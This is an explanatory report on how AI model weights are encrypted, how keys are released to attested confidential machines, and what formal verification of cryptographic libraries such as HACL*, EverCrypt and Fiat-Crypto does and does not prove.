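# Formally verified cryptography for protecting stored and transmitted AI model weights

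## How are model weights encrypted, and which code handles the keys?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The largest language models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, stored in files that run to terabytes, and anyone who has the files can run the model. Developers therefore encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only on the machines that train or serve the model. This protection depends on the software that encrypts the files, guards the keys, checks which machine is requesting a key, and moves the decrypted weights onto a graphics processor (GPU). Researchers have formally verified some of this software, mostly the cryptographic algorithms, which means a machine-checked proof shows that the code meets a precise specification on every input the proof covers. How much these proofs help a model's owner depends on where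 the verified code sits along the route from disk to GPU.

### What a thief gains, and what RAND asks of defenders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, is the most widely used account of the threat and drew on interviews with more than thirty security and AI experts. Weights are the product of costly data, algorithmic improvements and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the computing power for inference (producing outputs from a trained model), which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions.

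Rivals want the abilities stored in a model's weights. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six named Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. Distillation copies a model's abilities through its outputs, so encrypting the weights does not prevent it. Stealing the weights would give these companies the model itself.

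RAND sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. SL1 calls for at least 128-bit encryption of the weights, and SL2 calls for 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with every key in a key management system. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

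At SL4, RAND adds confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. The processor runs the sensitive program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the machine that the operating system and its administrators cannot read. RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attack, which GPU versions did not in 2024. It also requires that the key that encrypts the weights originate inside the TEE and stay there, and that the TEE run only prespecified, audited and signed code that outputs only the model's responses.

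SL5 goes much further, requiring weights to be kept either on a completely isolated network or inside devices modelled on hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant boxes that use keys without revealing them. Lost keys cannot be recovered, so the data they encrypt is lost too. SL5 also calls for formal verification of the hardware components most critical to the weights' security. RAND does not require this for the software that encrypts weights or releases keys, relying instead on audits, signatures and strict limits on suppliers. It judged SL5 "currently not possible" when it wrote.

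The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit industry group, is trying to make that level reachable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an opponent comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for weights to stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the computing. The leading laboratories are a long way from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3.

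### Keys, envelopes and attested machines

Authenticated encryption scrambles data with a secret key and attaches a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. Its most common form is AES-GCM. The sender uses a key K, a nonce N and a plaintext P to compute a ciphertext C and a tag T, written (C, T) = Enc(K, N, P). The nonce is a number that must never be used twice with the same key. Decryption recomputes the tag and returns P only if it matches T.

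In envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the weights, and a second, better guarded key, called the key-encryption key, encrypts the data key. Encrypting one key with another is called key wrapping, and decrypting it is called key unwrapping. Envelope encryption suits very large files because a 256-bit data key takes up 32 bytes whatever the size of the model. Only those 32 bytes have to be sent to the service that guards the key-encryption key, and an owner who replaces that key can rewrap the data key without re-encrypting terabytes of weights.

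The guarded service is a key management service (KMS), which holds top-level keys and uses them to unwrap data keys for authorised callers. Callers usually reach it over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most internet connections and authenticates the server. A well-built KMS never releases the top-level keys. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, points out that an attacker can then decrypt a model without knowing the key, as long as the KMS's access policy gives them permission.

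A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that contains a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the host, including the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. The two main technologies are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Remote attestation lets an outsider check a CVM before trusting it. The hardware signs a report containing measurements, which are hashes of the code the CVM has loaded, and the outsider compares them with the expected values.

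### The path of a weight file

Two published designs show how these pieces fit together, and combining them gives a path of nine steps. The first is the paper from Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The second is NVIDIA's reference architecture *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (last updated in June 2026), which lets a developer ship an encrypted model to hardware that a customer runs.

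1. Encryption under a data key. The model owner generates a data key and encrypts the weight file with it. The owner holds both the plaintext and the key at this point, and unless training also took place inside a TEE, other plaintext copies probably exist in the owner's storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying them.

2. Wrapping. The KMS encrypts the data key under its key-encryption key. The owner keeps the wrapped result and can erase the plain data key, after which only the KMS is able to recover it.

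3. Storage. The ciphertext and the wrapped key can sit almost anywhere. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows encrypted files inside the virtual machine's image, an encrypted disk, or a download service. The storage provider has neither plaintext nor a usable key. A thief can still copy the ciphertext and keep it for years, hoping for a breach of the KMS or an advance in codebreaking.

4. Network transfer. The receiving machine fetches the ciphertext, normally over TLS. A failure of TLS at this step exposes only data that is already encrypted. The connection that the machine later opens to the KMS is a different matter, since an attacker who controls the host is well placed to intercept it.

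5. Attestation of the receiving machine. The operator of the hardware starts a CVM from the model owner's image. As NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out, a verifier sends a fresh nonce, and software in the CVM gathers signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU along with measurements of the guest software, all bound to that nonce so that nobody can replay an old report. The verifier rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked credentials. The CVM has no key yet.

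6. Key release. A key broker, part of the KMS in NVIDIA's design, checks the requester's identity and the verifier's result against the owner's policy, and allows or refuses the request. The KMS still holds the only usable key. A wrong "yes" from this code gives the weights away however strong the cipher is.

7. Unwrapping. The KMS decrypts the wrapped data key. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the attestation report carries a short-lived public key from the CVM; the KMS encrypts the data key to it and sends the result back, in the same exchange as step 6. The KMS holds the plain data key for a moment, and the CVM holds it from then on.

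8. Decryption in the CVM. Code in the CVM decrypts the weights into memory that the host cannot read. Plaintext weights and the data key now share a machine with an inference server, a Linux kernel and their supporting libraries.

9. Transfer to GPU memory. The CVM re-encrypts the weights under keys that it has agreed with the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them into its own protected memory. The host carries ciphertext between the two. Both the CVM and the GPU hold plaintext.

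No one on the hardware operator's side should ever see plaintext. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* therefore requires any component that can access plaintext weights to run inside the attested boundary. At steps 8 and 9, those components include far more code than a cipher.

The last two steps vary with the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a shorter route in which the accelerator itself produces the attestation report and receives the data key, so the CPU only forwards ciphertext and needs no TEE. Thiergart and colleagues want something similar for SL5 but report that the market does not yet offer it. They note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a TEE in the CPU, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. If an accelerator has no confidential mode, a designer can attach it to the CPU's TEE and send it the weights unencrypted, which Pattern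 Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". This matters because laboratories use several kinds of chip. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the commentator elsiejang1 reports learning at an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's TPUs, its own AI accelerators, did not yet support confidential computing.

### Where the KMS sits

The KMS handles keys at steps 2, 6 and 7, and its location determines whose code and administrators the model owner has to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three possible locations.

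The easiest option is the cloud provider's own key management service (KMS), under the model owner's account. It often has built-in support for attestation-based policies. But an attacker who took over the owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services could find the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, find the key that protects them, add a new authorised user to the key's policy, and ask the KMS to decrypt, all while the cryptographic code worked as specified. The cloud provider also has the technical ability to bypass the policy.

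Running the KMS on the owner's own machine means the cloud account is no longer involved. The owner then has to secure a connection across the internet, build a service that protects its keys, and write code that correctly validates attestation reports, which the paper calls a "challenging engineering task". An error in that code would let an attacker substitute a malicious program that still passes validation.

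The third option runs the KMS inside the TEE next to the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's condition that keys stay within the TEE effectively requires this at SL4 and SL5. It is awkward to build because some current enclaves lack persistent storage or a reproducible source of secret randomness. This option also complicates verification, because it adds the key service to the trusted computing base (the hardware, software and tools that must all be correct for the security claim to hold) on the same machine that holds the plaintext.

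### What the designs disclose about key-release code

*Confidential Inference Systems* is a sketch and names no product or library for key release. It requires that all parties be able to audit the source code of the program inside the TEE and confirm that the running binary matches it, preferably through a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source and gets an identical file. The methods it lists do not include formal verification.

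NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* assigns steps 5 to 7 to two commercial products from the security company Fortanix. Confidential Computing Manager checks the attestation evidence, and Data Security Manager stores or wraps the model keys and releases them. NVIDIA calls this "one validated implementation" and allows other key managers in the same role. The document gives launch commands and version numbers for the hypervisor, firmware and drivers. For the Fortanix products, it points readers to usage and network-configuration guides and mentions no proof about the products' code.

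A second NVIDIA architecture is for customers who use Kubernetes, a system for running packaged software (containers) across many machines. NVIDIA builds it on open-source parts, including Kata Containers, which wraps each workload in a small virtual machine, and Trustee, which handles attestation and key release. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the AI container gets a key. An agent in the virtual machine sends hardware evidence to a key broker, which passes it to an attestation service. If attestation succeeds, the broker fetches the key from its backend and delivers it to a "Confidential Data Hub" inside the virtual machine, which hands it to the AI container in plaintext. The code for the open-source parts is public, so a team could already try to prove properties of it. However, the attestation service can delegate the checking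 of specialised hardware to services that NVIDIA and Intel run, so part of the decision to release a key may happen outside that code.

The container architecture is generally available and supports H100 and H200 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The AI company Cohere sells a similar service, although its main purpose is to protect customers' prompts. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the service as running inference in a confidential virtual machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU.

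### When the attacker controls the decrypting machine

Encryption at rest doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who controls the machine authorized to decrypt them, even with a perfect proof of AES-GCM. Inference requires the actual values of the weights, and homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is still far too slow for models of this size, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. The weights therefore have to be in plaintext somewhere at step 8. An attacker who already controls the machine holding them can read them from memory, or let the machine pass attestation and obtain the key through it.

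Confidential computing should prevent a host administrator, or a thief with a stolen disk, from reading the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not cover vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or physical attack. Vulnerable inference code is probably the most ordinary of these risks. The CVM has to parse data that arrives through an untrusted host, and a bug in any parser there could let an attacker run code inside the CVM, where the weights are in plaintext.

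Attestation does not catch such bugs because it only identifies which code is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that exploits this limitation, called "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". An owner discovers a flaw in an approved image and retires it, but forgets to revoke its permission in the KMS policy. The attacker starts the old image on genuine hardware. Its measurements still match an approved value, so the KMS releases the key, and the attacker uses the known flaw to steal the weights. Leaving a debug mode with access to the KMS would have much the same effect.

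At SL4, RAND adds a barrier behind the encryption that does not depend on software. Hardware, such as a cable of limited bandwidth, caps the total data that can leave the protected system each year at a small fraction of the weights' size, perhaps 5 per cent, so an attacker who reads the plaintext would still need years to copy the weights out.

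## What does a proof about cryptographic code establish?

Cryptographic code runs at almost every step between a stored weight file and the GPU, and developers describe a growing share of it as "formally verified". What such a proof establishes depends on its specification, the precise statement of what the code should do. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty verified systems in real use and warns that any verification success is relative, because the specification may be wrong or incomplete and the proof's assumptions may fail. Specifications also differ in what they cover, so two teams can both fairly call their code "formally verified" when one has proved that its code never corrupts memory and the other that its code computes AES correctly.

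### Four claims behind one word

Memory-safe code accesses only the memory it is allowed to use, so it never reads or writes past the end of a buffer or uses memory that the program has already released. Some tools prove both memory safety and the absence of crashes. Memory safety rules out flaws like Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL library that let attackers read parts of a server's memory over the internet. For model weights, such a flaw would be most dangerous in the confidential virtual machine that decrypts them.

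Memory-safe code can still compute the wrong answer. A proof of functional correctness shows that code always returns the output its specification requires, which rules out attacks that exploit wrong results. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues give two examples of such bugs from OpenSSL in *SoK: Computer-Aided Cryptography*. The project nearly released a faster version of AES-GCM that would have let attackers forge any message, and an arithmetic bug allowed attackers to recover a full key. Testing is a weak defence because it can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A routine that multiplies two 256-bit numbers has 2^512 of them.

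A proof of functional correctness does not always establish memory safety. Amazon's engineers explain in the documentation of s2n-bignum, a library of arithmetic routines in assembly language, that their model treats memory as one long array in which every read succeeds. A routine could therefore read beyond its buffer, return the right answer and still satisfy a correctness theorem, so they prove memory safety separately.

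The branches and memory accesses of constant-time code do not depend on secrets, though its running time may still vary with public values, such as the length of a file. This protects against attackers who time a computation or watch its effects on a shared cache, as researchers have done to recover RSA and AES keys. Such protection matters for a confidential virtual machine, which shares a processor with an untrusted host. Constant-time code is hard to write by hand. Barbosa and colleagues recount how a botched patch for a timing leak in TLS led to the Lucky 13 vulnerability in OpenSSL, and how the patch for Lucky 13 then introduced another leak. A constant-time proof covers only the leaks in its model, usually those through branches and memory addresses, and not others such as power consumption.

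Code written in constant-time style can still compute the wrong result. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, found an example in an implementation of FrodoKEM, an algorithm for agreeing on secret keys. One function compares two arrays without branching and should return 255 if they match and 0 if they differ. It collects all the differences into a 16-bit number d, subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 places when it should shift by 16, and keeps the lowest eight bits. If d is 65,535, subtracting 1 gives 65,534, which becomes 255 after the shift, so the function reports a match between arrays that differ. Tests with equal arrays, or with arrays that differ only in their low bits, would have passed. Because of the bug, the program could return a value that depended on a secret when it should have rejected the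 message.

A proof that code correctly implements an algorithm or protocol does not show that the design itself is secure. *Formally-Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hülsing and Oliveira, 2024) gives the example of Tetra, a radio standard that European police use widely, whose vulnerabilities let outsiders decrypt and inject messages. To establish a design's security, cryptographers typically prove that breaking it is at least as hard as solving a mathematical problem they believe to be intractable. One common definition calls a scheme (t, ε)-secure if every attacker who runs for time at most t succeeds with probability at most ε. Security proofs also come with conditions on use, such as AES-GCM's ban on repeated nonces. A functionally correct encryption routine will still accept a repeated nonce and return the ciphertext that the standard prescribes.

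### A worked example: remainders modulo 3329

ML-KEM is a standard method by which two machines agree on a secret key, and its designers intended it to resist quantum computers. Its arithmetic uses whole numbers from 0 to 3328, so the code must repeatedly replace a number x by its remainder on division by Q = 3329. An ordinary division instruction can take a time that depends on the numbers involved, which may be secret. Programmers therefore multiply by an approximation of 1/Q instead. Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with a function simplified from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. It uses the constant R = 1,290,168, which is 2^32 / Q rounded up:

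    quotient = (x × R) >> 32
    result   = x − quotient × Q

The operation ">> 32" shifts a number right by 32 bits, which divides it by 2^32 and rounds down. For x = 5000, the product x × R is 6,450,840,000. Dividing by 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, gives about 1.5, so the quotient is 1. The result is 5000 − 3329 = 1671, the correct remainder.

The theorem has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function then guarantees:

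*For every 64-bit number x, if x < 2Q, the function finishes without failing and returns x mod Q.*

The precondition allows x to be any of the 6,658 integers from 0 to 6657, and a proof by hand needs only two cases. If x is at most 3328, then x × R is at most 4,293,679,104, which is less than 2^32, so the quotient is 0 and the function returns x unchanged. If x is between 3329 and 6657, then x × R is between 4,294,969,272 and 8,588,648,376. Both bounds are at least 2^32 and less than 2 × 2^32, so the quotient is 1 and the function returns x − 3329.

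This argument treats the numbers as ordinary integers, but a processor stores them in words of fixed size. The product for x = 5000 is already too big for a 32-bit word, which would lose the top bits, where the quotient is held. A 64-bit word has ample room as long as x stays below 2Q. If the quotient came out too large, the function would subtract more than x, and an unsigned word cannot hold the negative result. The proof must therefore show that the answer is right, that neither multiplication overflows, and that the subtraction does not underflow. In the system that Ho and colleagues use, automated tactics prove all of this without human help.

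If a caller passes a larger x, the theorem no longer guarantees the result, though it may still be correct. For x = 7000, the quotient is 2 and the function correctly returns 342. A tester who tried every input up to two million would find no fault. The function first fails at x = 2,173,836, where the quotient is 653. Since 653 × 3329 is 2,173,837, one more than x, the subtraction underflows instead of giving the correct remainder, 3328. Depending on how the developer compiled the program, it either halts or continues with the incorrect value 2^64 − 1.

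*A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026) reports such a mismatch in an early version of Apple's code for ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. A missing step could, in rare cases, push inputs outside the expected range and produce incorrect output, and existing tests did not detect the problem. Apple's engineers found it because they proved both that each subroutine works and that the subroutines work correctly together.

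A verified caller's proof must show that x is below 2Q at every call, but an unverified caller may pass one that is too large. In *Project Everest*, Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues (2026) describe how their own verified libraries address this problem by turning preconditions into runtime checks, so that a careless caller gets an error instead of undefined results.

Theorems about complete operations have the same structure. For decapsulation, the step of ML-KEM that recovers the shared secret, Ho and colleagues assume a well-formed key object and prove that a successful call returns the shared secret the standard defines. They also prove that the function reports an invalid argument only if a buffer has the wrong length, and that the only other possible error is running out of memory.

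### Three ways to connect a proof to running code

The theorem about remainders concerns a mathematical model of the function, but the processor runs machine instructions. Any unproved link between the two is part of the trusted computing base, along with the specification and the proof checker. The size of that base depends largely on where the team starts.

Most of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library, is written in F\*, a language for writing code and proofs together. A tool called KaRaMeL translates the F\* code into C, which an ordinary compiler turns into machine code. HACL\* gives secret integers their own type, and F\* rejects any program that divides by a secret integer, branches on one or uses one as an array index.

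Users must trust F\*, its automated solver Z3, KaRaMeL and the C compiler. Ahman and colleagues count 26 bugs in F\* that could in principle have let it accept a false proof, three of them still open, though they add that typical programs rarely trigger such bugs. They proved the core of KaRaMeL's translation correct on paper but never verified the program itself, and their checks missed six errors in the translation or its support code. One involved the expression (255 + 1) / 2 with 8-bit numbers. In the source language, 255 + 1 wraps round to 0, so the answer is 0. C widens the numbers before adding them and gives 128, so a result correctly proved about the source would have been false of the C program.

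**Proving existing source code.** Ho and colleagues verify the programmer's code without changing it, partly because engineers are wary of owning and maintaining generated code. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate Rust code into a model in Lean, a proof assistant with a small proof-checking kernel. Users must trust Charon, Aeneas, the Rust compiler, the kernel, some compiled proof tactics, and hand-written descriptions of certain library functions and processor instructions. AI wrote most of the proofs in this project, but users do not need to trust it or any other proof author, because the kernel checks every proof.

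Apple starts from existing C code. Its engineers write a model of the code by hand and use a tool called SAW to prove that the model matches the code. They then translate the model automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle, where they compare it with the standard. They also prove that hand-optimised assembly routines match the C routines they replace. Apple assumes that the C compiler is correct.

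Both projects test for leaks but do not prove constant-time behaviour. Even a source-level proof would not rule out leaks in the compiled code, because compilers can turn constant-time source into code that branches on secrets. Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that this applies to libcrux, his own company's Rust library.

The s2n-bignum engineers prove theorems about the machine code bytes that the processor will run. The theorems assume that the code is loaded and the inputs are in the right places. They establish that execution eventually reaches a state in which the output buffer holds the correct result and only listed parts of the machine may have changed. Working on machine code removes the compiler and assembler from the trusted computing base, and it lets the team prove constant-time behaviour for the instructions themselves.

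In exchange, users must trust a hand-written model of the processor. The engineers test it by running random instructions on both the model and real hardware and comparing the results. Each round of automated testing does this for 30 minutes on eight cores. Users also rely on the proof checker, HOL Light, the OCaml system that runs it, and the program that extracts the bytes from the compiled file. HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines long, and nobody has found a soundness bug in it since 2003. If another project reassembles the source code, no systematic check confirms that it gets the same bytes. Barbosa and colleagues add that proofs about assembly are harder and that teams must repeat the work for each type of processor.

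For a short routine that handles secret keys, the machine-code method gives the strongest result of the three. Verifying a whole key management service this way would be laborious, so a large system will probably combine methods. mlkem-native, an open-source ML-KEM library to which Amazon engineers contribute, already does this. According to slides from Amazon Web Services (2026), the library's C code has proofs of memory and type safety, while the assembly also has proofs of functional correctness and constant-time behaviour.

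When software mixes verified and unverified code, it is important to know the verification boundary, the line between code that proofs cover and code that users trust without them. The boundary can fall within a single algorithm. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verifies a Rust implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, but only its portable version. A machine that uses one of the faster, processor-specific versions runs code outside the proof. Unverified code also sits between verified parts, in wrappers, platform detection and parsers. Bhargavan reports that bugs in his projects have repeatedly appeared in this glue code.

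### Why specifications need tests of their own

A proof cannot show that a specification expresses what its authors meant. If they copy a constant wrongly from a standard, code proved to match the specification will contain the same error. Bhargavan's colleagues twice had to correct the specifications of HACL\*, and Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports a wrong rounding constant in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM.

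Reviewing a specification is manageable. For ML-KEM, Ho and colleagues wrote 308 lines of core specification, compared with 2,349 lines of Rust and more than 25,000 lines of proof. They wrote the specification from the standard, independently of the code, and kept the standard's loops and variable names even where a neater version would have simplified the proofs. A reviewer can therefore compare the specification with the standard almost line by line.

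Their specifications also run as programs, though slowly, so they can test them on official test vectors, which are fixed inputs published with the correct outputs. A wrong constant that a reader overlooks will often produce a wrong output. But test vectors cover only a few inputs and may miss an error in a rare case that a reader would notice. Ho and colleagues also prove facts that should follow from a correct specification, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

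A specification can be true but too weak. If the theorem about remainders guaranteed only a result below 3329, a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. If it guaranteed only that the result leaves the same remainder as x, a function that returned x unchanged would satisfy it. Test vectors for ML-KEM would not expose either mistake if the full specification were correct and only the theorem linking it to the code were weak, so someone has to read the theorem. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes web pages that list each function's preconditions, guarantees and remaining assumptions, so that the programmers who know what the code is for can check them without learning Lean.

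## How were HACL*, EverCrypt and Fiat-Crypto built, and where do they run?

Two research projects produced much of the verified cryptography in today's browsers and operating systems. Microsoft Research started Project Everest in 2016 with INRIA, a French research institute, and Carnegie Mellon University. They planned to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified code, but finished only part of it. The project's cryptographic code consists of HACL\*, a library in C; ValeCrypt, a library of assembly routines; and EverCrypt, a single interface to both. Fiat-Crypto, from MIT, generates arithmetic routines for elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys and check signatures. Unlike EverCrypt, Fiat-Crypto cannot encrypt a file, which is the main difference between them for protecting model weights.

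### From a standard to C code

Work on an algorithm in HACL\* starts from a standards document written in English and pseudocode. *EverCrypt* (Protzenko, Parno and colleagues, 2019) describes how one team member translates the document into F\* as a mathematical function, and others check the translation against the original. For Curve25519, a popular elliptic curve for agreeing on keys, the basic arithmetic takes only four lines to specify. The four lines define a number as an integer from 0 to p − 1, where p = 2^255 − 19, and define addition and multiplication as the ordinary operations followed by taking the remainder on division by p.

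A programmer then writes a fast version in Low\*, a subset of F\* that resembles C, with arrays, pointers, fixed-size integers and manual memory management. A 255-bit number is stored as an array of five 64-bit integers. The programmer writes the theorem about the multiplication function as part of the function's type. It requires the caller to supply three arrays that are still allocated, and the two inputs must either be the same array or not overlap. If these conditions hold, the function changes only the output array, which then holds the product modulo p. F\* turns these statements into logical conditions and passes them to the solver Z3.

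Ahman and colleagues usually split such a proof in two. They show that the code matches a detailed specification, which describes the same steps as the code, and that this specification matches the short, readable one. This lets one person work on memory and overflow while another works on the mathematics.

Once F\* has checked the proofs, it deletes them and the specifications, then specialises the remaining generic code. For example, the four SHA-2 hash functions share one template, although two use 32-bit words and two use 64-bit words. Checking the word size at every operation would make the program very slow, so F\* fixes it before the program runs and produces four separate functions. KaRaMeL translates these into C through more than 80 small passes, many of which exist only to make the output look handwritten. Users can compile the C with GCC or Clang, or with CompCert, which has its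 own correctness proof but produces slower code.

Ahman and colleagues count about 245,000 lines of F\* and Vale source, which yield about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. For the C library alone, they count 212,000 lines of source and 101,000 lines of generated code. Bhargavan reports that the generated code comes with 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs for tasks such as handling different processors' byte orders. The stubs make up little more than 1 per cent of the code, but users have found more bugs in them than in the specifications.

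### Assembly with proofs

Plain C is too slow for some of this work. Ahman and colleagues report that code using a processor's special cryptographic instructions can run 8 to 10 times faster than ordinary C. To use those instructions, the team created Vale, a language for writing assembly code with preconditions and postconditions. Lecture slides by Swamy (2019) include a procedure that triples a number held in the register rax:

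    mov rbx, rax
    add rax, rbx
    add rbx, rax

If rax starts at 7, the first instruction copies 7 into rbx, the next raises rax to 14, and the last raises rbx to 21. The precondition requires rax to be below 100, which rules out overflow. The postcondition is that rbx ends at three times the original value of rax.

Vale converts the procedure into a list of instructions, stored as data inside F\*, and supplies a lemma about the effect of each one. F\* then proves that running the list on a model of the processor satisfies the postcondition. A simple printer writes the list out as text for an assembler. Users must trust the processor model, the printer and the assembler, but not Vale, because a mistake in Vale can only make a proof fail.

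The team also wrote a checker that tracks secret data through the instructions, and proved that any program it accepts is constant-time. While checking code they had ported from OpenSSL, they found that it left data derived from secrets in memory after it finished.

### How EverCrypt joins the two

EverCrypt offers one set of C functions for each kind of task, such as hashing or authenticated encryption. A developer names the algorithm when setting up the operation and can switch to another by changing that one line. EverCrypt also selects among several implementations of the same algorithm based on the processor. This is safe because the team proved that every implementation meets the same specification, so they all return identical bytes.

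A proof about C code that calls assembly needs a model of the call. This model has to connect Low\*'s representation of memory as typed arrays to Vale's representation of it as a single sequence of bytes, and C's named arguments to the registers where assembly reads them. It lays out the shared arrays as bytes, puts the arguments in the registers that Windows or Linux prescribes, runs the assembly on the processor model, and converts the memory back. The model stays manageable because the assembly never calls back into C. The trusted computing base includes the model's central definition, which is 17 lines long, and the other 1,595 lines of specification it relies on.

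EverCrypt must also avoid running instructions that the processor lacks, since they would crash the program. It therefore requires a proof that the processor supports an instruction set before code can use it. Calling the fast AES-GCM routine, for example, requires a proof that the processor has AES instructions. EverCrypt meets this requirement by running a verified routine that queries the processor and stores the answer. The query instruction, CPUID, exists only on Intel-compatible chips, so handwritten compiler switches specify what kind of processor EverCrypt is being built for. The proofs do not cover these switches, and Protzenko and colleagues warn that someone must audit them carefully.

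### AES-GCM at the scale of a weight file

A server that loads a large model may have to decrypt terabytes before it can answer its first request, so few operators would accept a verified cipher that ran several times slower than OpenSSL. AES-GCM encrypts data in 16-byte blocks and computes an authentication tag by multiplying in a finite field with 2^128 elements. OpenSSL's assembly code encrypts the data and computes the tag in a single pass, whereas the simplest program makes a separate pass for the tag.

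The Everest team's first verified assembly version reached 990 MB per second, compared with 6,400 for OpenSSL. A verified version in pure C was 3,670 times slower than the first assembly version. The team then ported OpenSSL's own code to Vale and proved it correct. OpenSSL's code consists of more than 1,100 lines of scripts that generate assembly, and its main loop has over 250 instructions. The loop processes six blocks at once, and encryption runs 12 blocks ahead of authentication to keep the processor busy. One researcher spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a rare case, then found and proved the property that made it correct.

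Protzenko and colleagues measured the result in 2019 on a 3.6 GHz Intel Core i9-9900K. For larger messages, it needed less than one processor cycle per byte, matching or beating OpenSSL. That is more than 3.6 GB per second on one core, so a terabyte takes under five minutes. The first verified assembly version would take about 17 minutes, and the pure C version about six weeks. Ahman and colleagues believe their code is still close to the best available, though they do not benchmark it continuously.

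At these speeds, the cipher may no longer be the bottleneck. Protzenko and colleagues downloaded a 1 GB file over QUIC, a newer alternative to TLS over TCP, using two existing programs. With 128-bit AES-GCM, one program ran at 41.0 MB per second with OpenSSL's cryptography and 41.1 with EverCrypt's. The other ran at 125.2 and 129.6 MB per second, respectively. EverCrypt's packet encryption could handle over 2.1 GB per second on its own, so other parts of the programs limited the download speed.

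The fast version runs only on x64 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, that have the required instructions. It is unclear what EverCrypt offers on other processors. Ahman and colleagues write that it falls back to C code from HACL\*, but the 2019 paper lists no C version of AES-GCM. *Evercrypt & HACL Rust bindings*, the documentation for a package that lets Rust programs call EverCrypt, directs users of other processors to a separate AES implementation from the RustCrypto project. Even if EverCrypt includes a verified C version, the measured ratio suggests that it would be too slow for terabytes of weights.

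An owner who serves a model from Arm machines therefore needs either a different cipher or another implementation of AES-GCM. HACL\* provides ChaCha20-Poly1305, an authenticated cipher that needs no special instructions. It comes in portable C and in faster versions for processors that can work on several numbers at once. In the 2019 tests, the portable version ran about a tenth as fast as EverCrypt's AES-GCM. That is slow for a terabyte on one core, but an owner who encrypts the file in separate pieces can decrypt them on many cores at once.

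### How Fiat-Crypto turns a prime into code

Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on arithmetic modulo a large prime, and programmers have traditionally written the code for this arithmetic by hand for each prime and type of processor. The resulting bugs are hard to find because many appear only when a rare combination of digits produces an unexpected carry. Fiat-Crypto instead generates the code by adapting a template to a particular prime and word size. Its developers proved the library of templates correct in the proof assistant Coq.

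Curve25519 shows what the generator has to work out. A 64-bit processor can store a number a in five pieces of 51 bits each:

    a = a0 + a1·2^51 + a2·2^102 + a3·2^153 + a4·2^204

Multiplying a by b gives 25 products of pieces, some of which are too large for the five positions. The product a1·b4, for instance, has a weight of 2^51 × 2^204 = 2^255. Because p = 2^255 − 19, dividing 2^255 by p leaves a remainder of 19, so the code can move this product to the lowest position if it multiplies it by 19. The lowest piece of the result is therefore

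    a0·b0 + 19·(a1·b4 + a2·b3 + a3·b2 + a4·b1)

before the code carries any excess into the next piece. The user of the generator chooses the number of pieces and the order of the carries.

Everything except the prime is untrusted, according to notes that accompanied an early version of the code and are preserved in TrustedFirmware's *Add third_party/fiat from boringssl*. A bad choice of carries may make the code slow but should not make it wrong, so a reviewer needs to check only that the prime is correct. According to the same notes, the generator could not finish the subtraction routine for the curve P-256 within a week. An experimental branch produced the routine, but it used unverified specialisation code.

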